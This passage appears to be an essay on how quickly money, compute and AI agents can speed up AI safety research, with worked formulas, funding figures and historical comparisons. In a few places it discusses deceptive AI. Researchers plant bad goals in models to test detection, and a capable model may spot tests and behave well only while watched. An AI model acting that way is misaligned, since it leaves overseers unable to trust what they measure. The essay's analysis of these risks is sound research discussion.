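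In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous ptd (2026) wants companies to promise to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety once their models reach 205 points on an index of AI capability. The 25 percent figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's cost that goes to safety. The comparison is loose, but an outsider could at least tell when the promise fell due.

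### Failures with a score and ideas without one

Researchers can measure progress on some safety problems quickly. For example, they can count how often a model shows sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), change its training and count again. When OpenAI made its promise in 2023, it wrote that metrics for progress on alignment were becoming more useful and that researchers could study many of the problems in existing models. When a failure can be measured, AI agents could in principle try many remedies at once, so spending on computing power could replace some of the work of scarce researchers.

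Choosing what to research still takes judgment, because a score doesn't show whether a line of work is worth pursuing. In 2023 OpenAI used its GPT-4 model to write explanations of all 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, in the older model GPT-2. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of what a neuron did. OpenAI's researchers found most of those neurons uninteresting. They could measure how good each explanation was, but they still had to judge whether explaining single neurons would make AI safer.

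Poor judgment can cancel the advantage of having many cheap researchers. By the earlier formula for picking the best of several attempts, choosing among ten ideas gives a gain of 0.77 if the correlation between an idea's score and its outcome is 0.5. Choosing among a thousand ideas gives a gain of only 0.65 if the correlation is 0.2.

Control of an AI system much smarter than its overseers is even harder to measure, because people may not be able to tell whether its work is good. In 2023, OpenAI suggested deliberately training models with bad goals and checking whether safety methods detect them. This partly solves the problem, because researchers know the right answer in advance and can score the methods. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

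### Readiness, users and the market

The same division appears in how mature the science is. Researchers can already work on sycophancy in today's models. OpenAI wrote that current methods would not be enough for superintelligence and that the field needed new breakthroughs. Hammond called the understanding of how powerful AI could go wrong "immature at best". The Institute for Progress holds that Warp Speed's methods suit tasks that need no major breakthrough. By that rule, the hardest part of alignment is a poor candidate for a crash program. Similarly, AIDS researchers could test drugs quickly, but nobody knew how to design a vaccine.

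Urgency is easier to establish, because a safety method that arrives after a dangerous system is in use may be worth very little. This makes speed more valuable, though the science is no easier.

AI companies are the obvious users of safety research. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Companies will readily adopt a method that is cheap or improves their product. It's less clear that they would adopt one that makes a model slower or delays its release while rivals carry on. Synthetic fuels had buyers only while oil was expensive, and safety methods that put a company at a disadvantage could likewise lose their users unless governments require them.

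Companies also have too little reason to pay for some safety research. They lose money if their chatbot deceives customers, but a disaster would mostly hurt other people. Hammond gives the example of models designed to be easy to understand, which private firms are unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on if the models perform worse. Donors get more for their money by funding this neglected work than by fixing faults that companies would have fixed anyway.

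### What ten times the money would buy

Suppose the field's budget rose tenfold and all of it went on pay. By the formula given earlier, the number of researchers would grow by a factor of 10^(e/(1+e)), where e is the supply elasticity. With e = 1, the field would get 3.2 times as many people, each costing 3.2 times as much. With e = 3, it would get 5.6 times as many, each costing 1.8 times as much.

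The right value probably differs by type of worker. Many training programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, so more money could bring in many more beginners. But experienced researchers who can supervise them are scarce, and Coefficient Giving is already encouraging grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for the best people.

Computing power loosens this limit, because safety researchers buy too small a share of the world's chips to affect the price. AI agents loosen it further, because they don't need years of training and can switch subjects at almost no cost, while NIH scientists needed a great deal of money to change topics. If the budget later falls, a laboratory can rent fewer computers without ending anyone's career, so the surge need not leave too many researchers competing for grants.

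But people remain necessary for whatever agents do badly. If agents take over a share f of the work on each project, the same researchers can complete at most

1 / (1 − f)

times as many projects. With f = 0.5 this is twice as many, and with f = 0.9 it is ten times. At e = 1, a tenfold budget could therefore support about 6 times as many projects in the first case and 32 times in the second. The difference depends on how well agents can do tasks that have no quick score, such as choosing a question and checking whether an answer means anything.

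Agents also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

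If agents can do three-quarters of capability research but only half of safety research, they could make capability research up to four times faster and safety research up to twice as fast. Safety research would then speed up but still fall further behind. This is plausible because capability research has plenty of clear tests.

### Does money now buy time?

Coefficient Giving considers a dollar today worth more than one two years from now, especially if many new donors are about to arrive, because organizations need months or years to hire people and make plans. It reports having more promising projects than people to run them. It has also adopted some wartime practices, including recruiting founders for projects that nobody has proposed. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

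Coefficient's own staff are one of the bottlenecks. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, claims that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that this money would usually sit unused otherwise. One reader replied that five existing organizations could each make good use of another $10 million immediately. Coefficient answered that some groups want other donors, some proposals fall below its standard, and others are waiting for review. The proposals awaiting review support the claim of a bottleneck, but those below the standard suggest that returns are already diminishing.

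A formal case for early spending comes from Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Moving some from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The two results are more alike than they look. Probability P and total hazard H over the period are related by

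P = 1 − e^(−H)

so H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, or by about half in both. Gan also finds that committing the computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works costs little. However, the model assumes that the research produces knowledge that reduces the hazard, which is what skeptics doubt.

Skeptics can point to the cancer virus program and HIV vaccine research, where money did not produce the missing ideas in time. A larger budget for a field that lacks basic concepts may simply produce more work on whatever is easy to measure. There is also reason to doubt that research will quickly follow the money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events since 2005, finds that money and researchers' attention rarely rise together and that one often follows the other by years, though this doesn't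 show which causes which.

A more serious objection is that safety research can speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular products. OpenAI's automated alignment researcher could presumably have worked on capabilities too. A critic responding to the recruitment post called a past Coefficient Giving grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Gan's conclusion about early commitment also fails if safety work advances capability.

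A project's value depends on how much more it speeds up safety methods than dangerous capabilities. A project that brings a safety method forward by six months and a dangerous capability forward by two gains four months for safety. If those figures are reversed, the project does harm, however good its results look. Work on detecting deception or securing models against theft probably has a better balance than work that makes agents more reliable in general, though nobody has measured it well.

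These arguments mostly concern different kinds of research. The case for spending quickly is strongest for failures that researchers can already measure, where computing power may be able to replace scarce people. It is weaker for aligning systems smarter than their overseers, where the earlier cases favor smaller, longer grants to people with competing ideas, as Bush recommended for basic science. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, is a large bet on one group. The bet could still succeed, but a sponsor facing this much uncertainty would also want to fund groups that disagree with Resolution. Coefficient provides over half of the money in the funders' table, a larger share than the Gates Foundation provides for malaria research.

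### A hazard that grows during the work

Unlike Apollo, which met its goal once astronauts had landed on the moon and returned, AI safety has no endpoint, because each new model may fail in ways the last one did not. It is more like malaria control, where nets wear out and mosquitoes become resistant to insecticides, so steady spending only holds the disease at its current level.

AI also keeps getting more capable while safety researchers work, whereas NASA's target stayed fixed. Some of this progress comes from companies that also fund safety research. If capabilities improve twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a two-year safety project must cope with what would previously have been four years of progress. To keep up by hiring alone, the field would need at least twice as many researchers, which at e = 1 would cost four times as much.

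Measurements may also become less reliable as models improve. Testing a patient's viral load does not change it, but a capable model may recognize a test and behave well only during it. A falling failure rate could then mean that models had become safer or just better at spotting tests. Researchers would need to keep replacing their tests and looking for evidence inside the models.

Slowing the hazard also gives researchers more time. During the pandemic, restrictions postponed infections until vaccines were ready. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could catch up. In Gan's model, however, cutting capability research in addition to customers' computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point. That result depends on safety research making good use of the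 computing power it gets. If the field lacks ideas rather than computers, it needs time more than money, and a slowdown would help more than the model implies.
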